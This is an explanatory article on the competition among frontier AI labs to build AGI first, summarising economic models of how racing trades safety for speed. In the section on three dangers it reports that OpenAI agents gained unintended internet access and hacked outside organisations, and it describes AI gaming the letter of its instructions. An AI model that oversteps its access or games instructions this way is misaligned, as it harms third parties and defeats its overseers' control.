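# The race between AI labs to build AGI first, and whether it matters who leads

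## What the race is and the two questions it raises

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The competitors are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Several of their founders have warned that AGI could end in catastrophe. One reason they have given for building it anyway is that somebody worse would otherwise build it first.

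That reason rests on two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. The first is about whether competition to build AGI first raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The second is about whether that chance depends on which company leads.

### The competitors in late 2026

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft, the largest outside shareholder, has put in more than $13 billion.
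- Anthropic makes Claude and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth over $100 billion, by the count in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).
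- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays for it, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of Alphabet's votes through a special class of shares.
- xAI makes Grok. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in an all-stock deal announced in February 2026. Musk holds about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 82% of its votes, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026*. He may soon run something larger, since committees of directors are discussing a merger with his car company, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*.
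- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for its AI work mainly out of advertising. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares.
- The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded and financed through his hedge fund, High-Flyer; the listed e-commerce company Alibaba; and two younger firms, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which both counted Alibaba among their early backers.

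These companies are financially linked. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, one of its competitors. Alphabet and Microsoft both joined the $26 billion private placement that accompanied Anthropic's listing, so Microsoft now has money in both OpenAI and its closest rival. An investor with shares in two labs loses less when one overtakes the other. The founders who hold the votes don't have that protection, and at xAI and Meta, a single founder at each company holds most of the votes.

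### A race without a finishing line

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This test is economic, so a system could pass it by doing most paid jobs well while failing at original mathematics. Because the definition also requires autonomy, a brilliant system could fail if somebody had to supervise every step. The charter does not specify which jobs count or who decides.

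OpenAI had agreed to share revenue with Microsoft until it reached AGI, so the two companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. The October 2025 version of their deal required an independent panel of experts to confirm it. The companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. Five months later, at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) takes these remarks from a report in *The New Stack* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

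Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found some who think it arrived several years ago and others who think today's systems still lack something essential. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that the first large language models were already general, though not very able, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while an early chatbot could attempt many tasks but was weak at them.

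International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that no lab has defined "winning" in a filing. A top score on a public test does not bring in revenue by itself, and the model that companies use may not be the one that reasons best.

Without a finish line to measure from, a lab's position can only be measured against its rivals. The leader is the lab with the most capable model at a given time. Its lead is the gap between it and the next lab, which can be measured in months or in capability, and the choice of unit matters a good deal.

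### Why being first might matter

The most obvious reason is money. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's account of its filings. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 70% over the same quarter. In that article, Brockman conceded that OpenAI had at first struggled to gain traction in coding agents, a market where Anthropic's Claude Code was already prominent. Being early with a product brings customers, but OpenAI's later growth suggests that a company can recover from a late start.

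Financial commitments also make it harder to slow down. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. The company can pay this from its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it can pay the rest only if revenue keeps rising steeply or investors keep covering the difference.

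The other reason for wanting to be first, recursive self-improvement, is specific to AI. It means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. To build a better model, researchers propose a change to the training method, write the code, run an experiment, study the result and propose the next change. A model that can do part of this work shortens the cycle, so the next model arrives sooner, can do a larger part, and shortens the cycle again. International Business Times Australia reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's own published timeline puts recursive self-improvement in early 2027. Grey and Segerie (2025) worry in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that it could produce jumps in capability too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems involved.

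Automated AI researchers could widen a leading lab's advantage in capability even if its lead in time stayed the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two labs follow the same path three months apart and each makes one unit of progress a month. The leader is then three units ahead. Now suppose that automated researchers raise each lab's pace tenfold as soon as it reaches the necessary capability. By the time the follower reaches that point, the leader has worked at the new pace for three months, and the gap has grown from three units to thirty, which is two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

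The lead in months will grow as well only if the leader has some advantage that the follower will not get when it reaches the same point, such as chips bought with the early revenue. Copying shortens the lead, because a follower that learns the leader's methods can skip the failed experiments.

This example depends mostly on the tenfold figure, which may be far too high. If half of a research project consists of waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. The three-month lead would then be worth six months of progress at the old rate, which would be a disadvantage for the follower but hardly a decisive one. So whether a small lead could become permanent depends on how much of the research AI can speed up, and on whether leads last long enough for the effect to build.

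### Speed, safety and three dangers

Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise arrive first. Pacing means developing more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. The two conflict because safety work needs researchers and chips that could be used to build the next model, and above all because it needs time between finishing a model and releasing it. A lab that is three months ahead can spend most of that time on testing and still release first, but a lab that is two weeks ahead would lose its lead if it tested for that long.

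Grey and Segerie call race dynamics a "risk amplifier" because the pressure to deploy before adequate testing makes every other kind of risk more likely and more severe. OpenAI gave an example from its own experience in *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman. In September the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It added that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported. A lab in that position bears the full competitive disadvantage of its caution, even though a catastrophe would harm everyone.

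The conflict is only partial. Brockman told interviewers that winning corporate clients means building confidence in the technology, and a model that ignores instructions sells badly. But customers pay for reliability in ordinary use, and they would not notice the benefit of months of testing for a rare and disastrous failure.

Labs have still promised to pace their work. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) observed that the new shareholders' demand for profit will test that commitment. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to work at times with governments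 and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Caution of this kind is meant to prevent three dangers.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, and it can happen without anyone meaning harm. For example, a system may score well on a task by following the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. In mid-2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) gained internet access that nobody had meant to give them and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cites the incident in a passage on risks that do not come from malicious humans.

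Misuse occurs when the system does what its user wants, but the user wants to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid.

The remaining danger is that power concentrates in the hands of whoever controls the system, even if the system works perfectly and nobody breaks a law. In September 2026, Altman named this as one of two ways AI progress could go very badly, the other being humans losing control to AI.

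Grey and Segerie call harm "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity could still recover, and "existential" if humanity could not recover. Writers on the race usually use "catastrophe" for both.

Competition affects the dangers differently. More labs working under more pressure plausibly means more misalignment and more misuse, since each lab has less time to test and malicious users have more systems to try. But competition may also make it harder for one company to concentrate power. OpenAI defends competition on this ground in its November essay, and the argument has some merit even though it suits OpenAI's interests. A leader has to be careful to prevent misalignment, but it also has to be trustworthy, because even a very careful company could abuse its power.

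### Separating the race from the leader

The race could have few labs or many, and the lab in front could be careful or careless, which gives four possible worlds. The percentages below are invented chances of catastrophe under four different views of how the world works, and only their pattern matters.

| View | Few racers, careful leader | Few racers, careless leader | Many racers, careful leader | Many racers, careless leader |
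|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the race matters | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the leader matters | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Both matter | 5% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| The leader matters only while rivals are few | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

All four views are coherent. Someone who thinks that only the race matters believes competition would determine how any lab behaves, whatever its founders intended. Those who think only the leader matters believe that a lab's own habits and controls decide the outcome, and that a careful lab stays careful even when a rival is close behind. The last row describes a mixed view, in which a lab's good character makes a difference until competitive pressure becomes strong enough to override it.

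Suppose a group of worried people founds a careful lab in a world with few racers and a careless leader. If the new lab takes the lead, the world moves from the second column of figures to the third. The risk then falls from 20% to 5% on the view that only the leader matters, but rises from 5% to 20% on the view that only the race matters. It stays the same on the other two views, on one because the better leader and the extra racer cancel out, and on the other because crowding removes the advantage of a better leader. If the new lab joins the race without taking the lead, the world moves from the second column to the fourth, and the risk doesn't fall on any of the four views.

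The table simplifies in at least two ways. It uses the number of racers to represent how intense the competition is, but two closely matched labs may race harder than six that are far apart. It also combines all dangers into a single percentage, though some can fall as others rise. Someone who fears concentrated power most might therefore enter lower numbers in the columns for many racers than in those for few.

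Some people in the industry both fear the race and care who wins it. Amodei, who runs one of the leading labs, wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) portrays him as believing he must reach AGI before reckless people do, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a scientist forced to sprint in a race he did not want. These portrayals are a columnist's summary of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, so they are weak evidence of what either man thinks, but they show that a person can hold both beliefs.

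### What could count as evidence

Nobody can test either claim directly, because that would take many copies of the world, some with a race and some without, each run until AGI arrived. Researchers have instead argued from general principles and built mathematical models, which show what follows from assumptions about how competitors behave. They have also run experiments and simulation games that resemble a race, with stakes far below the real ones. Court cases have made public founders' letters and testimony, which are good evidence of what the founders told each other but weaker evidence of whether they were right. Other evidence includes forecasts, measurements of the gaps between labs, and graded comparisons of their safety practices. The nearest thing to a test is perhaps how labs behaved when a rival drew close, but no catastrophe happened in those years. Their behavior can show whether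 they dropped or kept a safeguard, but not how much that choice changed the final risk.

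## The first mathematical model: giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest mathematical model of the race, and one of the simplest. It began as an eight-page report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Later researchers have changed the model's assumptions, so we can check which of its conclusions depend on those assumptions.

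### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several labs compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources and stays fixed during the race. Each lab also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is c − s, and the lab with the highest score builds the AI first. For example, a lab with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 1 scores −0.1, so it loses to a lab with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.1.

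The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference. A lab values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the lab gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much worse it rates a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 the lab doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it rates a rival's success as badly as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, read the values in between as percentages, so e = 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, which would describe labs that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

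They then looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing only its own. Labs could reach one without calculating anything if each kept cutting its precautions in response to the others until another cut would no longer benefit it.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose all the labs know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can accept defeat for a payoff of s(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability s. Or it can overtake the leader by dropping its safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ.

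The runner-up does better by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e, because above that the runner-up would lower its own safety to overtake. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.4, which would earn it almost 0.4 rather than the 0.3 it would get by losing. If the leader drops to 0.4, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would earn it no more than the 0.2 it gets by losing. So the runner-up stays behind, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

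With the lead still at 0.2, the results for three levels of enmity are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 80% |

The runner-up loses in every row, but it still determines how safe the winner is, because it cuts its own precautions just enough that the leader would lose the race by adding any more.

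### When distrust makes the race more dangerous

The labs' abilities and the technology are the same in all three rows. Only how bad each lab thinks a rival's victory would be changes, and that raises the risk from zero to 80%. In this model, believing that a rival's victory would be terrible makes the race more dangerous, whether or not the belief is true.

This is awkward for anyone who founds a lab to stop a distrusted rival from reaching AGI alone. Suppose the new lab replaces the runner-up at the same distance behind the leader, but its enmity is 1 instead of 0.5. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, even if the new lab's staff worry about safety more than anyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that governments will reason similarly, and that officials will tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival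 seems unacceptable.

Founders of such a lab could reasonably reply that the model counts only disasters caused by skipped precautions. If the leader they distrust used a perfectly controlled AGI to seize power, that would also be a catastrophe, but the percentages in the table don't include it.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every lab the same enmity, but the derivation of Δ/e uses only the runner-up's enmity toward the leader. In the model, a leader's good intentions therefore make it no safer unless the runner-up believes in them.

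Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because the model measures the harm of a rival's victory relative to that of a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a model of two countries racing toward superintelligence. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C is the harm from an uncontrolled AI, relative to the value of winning safely. On the older scale, enmity is e = W/(1 + C). In a winner-takes-all race, where W is 1, enmity is 1 if C is 0, 0.5 if C is 1, and 0.2 if C is 4. The three rows of the table could therefore describe equally bitter rivals who differ only in how bad they think a catastrophe would be. The conversion also shows that the original model could already represent values of C above 1, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues.

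Fear of a rival raises e, while fear of AGI itself lowers it. In the model, people with both fears have a reason to race only to the extent that they fear the rival more.

Labs could also lower enmity by sharing the prize. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which every lab promises to give away part of any enormous AI profits. Suppose a dollar given to good causes is worth 60% as much to a lab as a dollar it keeps. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a pledge of about 71% of the profits lowers the effective enmity to 0.2, and the leader can take full precautions. The leader's expected payoff also rises from 0.4 to 0.71, because a certain but smaller prize is better than a large one with a 60% chance of ruin. The clause would be difficult to enforce because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings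 and keep the money.

### More labs, and what they know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues averaged the risk over many possible races by drawing each lab's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, ability mostly decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. Raising μ lowered the risk in every version of the model. When μ was close to zero, labs barely differed in ability and the only equilibrium was to take no precautions.

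They solved the model for three states of knowledge. The percentages below come from their formulas, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each lab knows | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| No lab's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every lab's capability | 42% | 67% |

More labs usually means more danger. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the best two of n labs is μ/(n + 1), so in a larger field the leader has a smaller lead and can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken. The exception is when each lab knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak labs take risks in that case, and a weak lab is less likely to come first in a large field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two labs to 1.3% with five.

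Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that races were safest when labs knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. At full enmity, races were at least as dangerous when capabilities were public as when each lab knew only its own, because a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut its precautions. At lower enmity, public knowledge could be safer. With two labs, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

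*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) showed that the warning against public knowledge also depends on the original model's assumption that the higher score always wins. Their model gives the lower-scoring competitor a chance of winning, which shrinks as the race becomes more "decisive". As that chance disappears, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, so the original result is a special case.

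Learning a rival's capability can have opposite effects in the model. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, since the one behind would gain little by skimping on safety, while those who learn that they are close cut their precautions sharply. With enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, making capabilities public raised the risk of disaster only when decisiveness was above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 in score wins about 77% of the time. Below that level, where luck matters more, publishing capabilities made disaster less likely.

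Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so it hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information about that large gap might have prevented the buildup. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed the United States that it was narrowly behind in a race it had given low priority. The researchers chose these cases to explain the model, so the cases don't test it, and nobody measured the risk in any of them.

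Confidence about reaching AGI can make a race more dangerous, just as a close rival can. More decisive races were usually riskier in their model, and they suggest that competitors who expect quick and certain progress treat a race as decisive. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that countries had more reason to race when they were more certain about what building superintelligence would take. If both are right, a widespread belief that AGI is close and achievable would encourage labs to cut corners even if no lab moved closer to its rivals.

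### Changing the other assumptions

In the original model, each lab makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Enmity still raises the risk wherever it has any effect, but a larger lead is no longer always safer. A hostile and capable trailing country gambles on deploying early, and the risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among human players. The advice about secrecy may not hold under repeated choices either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises later work in which hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

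Another simplification is that labs can choose any level of safety, such as 0.4. Roussel and colleagues think governments face a cruder choice between pausing and racing, and they assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under their formulas, a leader may pause even while its rival races. In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty and a lead of 0.2, the leader prefers to do so once C exceeds about 1.4, and the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's pause lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, but raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

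Both models keep the assumption that more safety means less speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets the strength of this conflict vary. In its model, labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If only safe systems sell, as may be true of self-driving cars, the conflict is weak, and closely matched labs keep their precautions. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict is more likely for AI. In that case, the original conclusion that a close race is dangerous still holds, because helping the weaker lab catch up makes both labs cut corners on safety.

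The original model is too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents hacked outside organisations in 2026, before any lab had won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well, it rose in all three states of knowledge. Part of the benefit of each competitor's caution now went to its rival, so each took less care. If both competitors' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, the formula for the safety level they choose gives 55% of its value in the original model.

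A disaster may also not hurt everyone equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a country that minds disaster less than its rival does, and gave autocracies as the likely example. That country takes less care over safety, and its more careful rival responds by lowering its own safety below the level it would choose against another careful country. The risk therefore depends partly on the character of the competitors.

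The assumption that labs differ only in capability matters most when asking who should lead. Jensen and colleagues compared giving cheap computing power to a more careful lab with giving it to a less careful one. In one version, the careful lab believes safety is harder to achieve. Helping it is better than helping its rival if the rival is far more complacent and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the careful lab is only somewhat more careful, helping it often makes disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy to any single lab makes the outcome almost perfectly safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on precautions.

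In another version of the model, the careful lab would suffer more from a disaster. For many settings, it was then better to help the less careful lab. A lab that fears disaster keeps most of its precautions even when it is behind, while a reckless lab cuts its own when behind but has less need to when ahead. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, but did not prove that they hold for all combinations. They also assumed that every lab wants to win and cares about safety only because it would lose the prize in a disaster, and they note that the result would not apply to a lab that cared purely about safety.

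## Later models: more labs, shared danger and mutual restraint

Since late 2025, researchers have built models of the race in which labs choose how fast to go, and in some of them labs react to each other. In all the models, competition can push labs to go faster than they would choose as a group. The models give different results when one lab slows down alone, which matters to any lab that hopes to make the race safer by example.

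### Racing toward a bad outcome

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each company divides limited resources, such as researchers and chips, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI causes "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

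Suppose more and more companies share the industry's fixed pool of resources. A company that spends on safety loses time, and if it has rivals, one of them could build AGI first during the delay. Each new competitor makes that more likely, so every company moves part of its budget from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. It is useful to measure the chance of catastrophe given that AGI has been built, because a slow race could otherwise look safe just because nobody had built AGI yet.

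The number of companies also affects whether AGI is worth building. Each company can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level, but above that level they race even though each expects a loss.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the losers, while a catastrophe is worth −100 to every company. With two evenly matched companies and a 20% chance of catastrophe, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. With four companies and a 30% chance, each can expect 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 100 = −12.5, so all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that quits does not stop the other three. If their race still has a 28% chance of catastrophe, a company that quits can expect −28, which is worse than −12.5, so each company stays in the race.

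Dziuda gave this reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She and her colleagues think it helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone would let a company spend more on safety without falling behind. The model shows that an executive could sincerely fear AGI and still race to build it, but it doesn't rule out less flattering explanations, such as a wish to keep smaller competitors out.

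Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can lower the chance of a catastrophe when there are few companies and raises it when their number is above the critical size. This is plausibly because bringing AGI closer magnifies the gain or loss a company expects from the race. A company that expects a gain has more to lose from an accident and spends more on safety, while one that expects a loss has more reason to try to win before a rival causes a catastrophe. Restricting chips could therefore make a catastrophe more likely when there are few companies. To apply this result, a government would need to know whether the number of companies is above or below the critical size, which depends on the value of the prize and the chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows either.

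UChicago Harris also reports that if one company can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Credibility matters because a company could promise caution, wait for its rivals to slow down and then speed up. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private companies, even though it would add a competitor.

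Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In this model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so successfully takes almost everything. Tan defines a "suicide region" as the conditions under which both players rush to deploy even though they expect a loss.

In a simplified version, let V be the prize, p the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, and D the harm the catastrophe would do to each player. A player that deploys first can expect (1 − p)V − pD. A player that lets its rival go first can expect −pD, since it gets no prize and faces the same risk of catastrophe. Going first is better by (1 − p)V. D cancels out, so neither player has a reason to wait, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

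Raising D makes deployment a worse bet. If V and D are both 100, deploying has a negative expected value once p is above 50%. If D is 1,000, that threshold falls to about 9%. The players deploy in either case, so a worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger. Tan infers that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, would not stop the race. The proposed remedies are to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the harm, or to share the prize, as under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied.

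The cancellation depends on the simplified version's strong assumption that p is the same no matter who deploys or when. If waiting gave safety researchers time to lower p, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can settle into stable restraint when the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. Their players choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will continue.

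### The prize and the harm to rivals

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much of the rush comes from competition for the prize. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets 5%, and the lab chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed for the whole period. The hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet, rises as models become more capable and as they improve faster. It falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have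 been. A slower lab therefore reaches each dangerous stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer there.

Two things make a lab go faster than the labs would want as a group. The first is competition for a commercial prize, which labs that finish early are more likely to win. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three finish together. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at one lab would destroy all three, but each lab counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

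To see how these add up, consider how much safety a lab would need to gain before it accepted another month of delay. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added together. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because the only cost of the delay is receiving the rewards a month later. A racing lab demands

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

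where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. The contest accounts for 7.5% of it, ordinary impatience for 0.25%, and the harm to rivals for the other 0.5%. A racing lab therefore turns down many delays that the three labs together would accept.

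| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One rule for all labs, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all labs, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

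These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and the other rows are the model's results.

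Those results depend on starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan started from 25% instead, the common rule lowered the chance to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

The very long delay depends on two further assumptions. The first is that safety knowledge reliably grows with time, and that half of it would accumulate at the normal rate even without dedicated computing power. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. A delay would also help less if studying today's models reveals little about much stronger ones. The second assumption is that the labs lose only about 3% a year by waiting. The model leaves out their income from customers during takeoff and anything the public would lose by getting better AI later.

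It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest and how much from labs ignoring part of the harm their research causes. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the harm from its own research, removing the contest eliminates only a further 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the harm. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% in the version that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

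More labs also make the race more dangerous in Gan's model. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. The danger rises because each added lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and one more company whose losses they ignore. The reason is different in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where companies divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power.

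In the main version, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. Gan also tried giving each lab its own fixed hazard, so that every new lab added to the danger directly. Individual labs could then slow down as the field grew, but the total risk still rose with each lab added, from one lab to five.

### One lab slows down, or all of them do

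If one of Gan's three labs adopts the pace of the common rule and almost stops capability research, its two rivals reduce their own research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three labs followed that pace. A smaller cut achieves a similar share of the reduction. If the lab cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

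The rivals might even speed up. When one lab drops back, the others have a better chance of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to be careful. But each also gains more by getting ahead of the other remaining labs, because the prize is now mostly between them. If one of N labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as the value each lab would have without it. With two labs this is always true, but with three the prize must be more than three times as large, and with five more than fifteen times. A lab that slows down slightly is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are many labs.

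In this model, a voluntary agreement to limit speed would fail because each lab would gain by breaking it. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies promised safety controls and audits in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so every lab has the same reason to race as before.

The accord could still reduce risk if it led labs to do more safety work. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if they didn't put all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, so the comparison can't show whether the accord will change labs' safety work.

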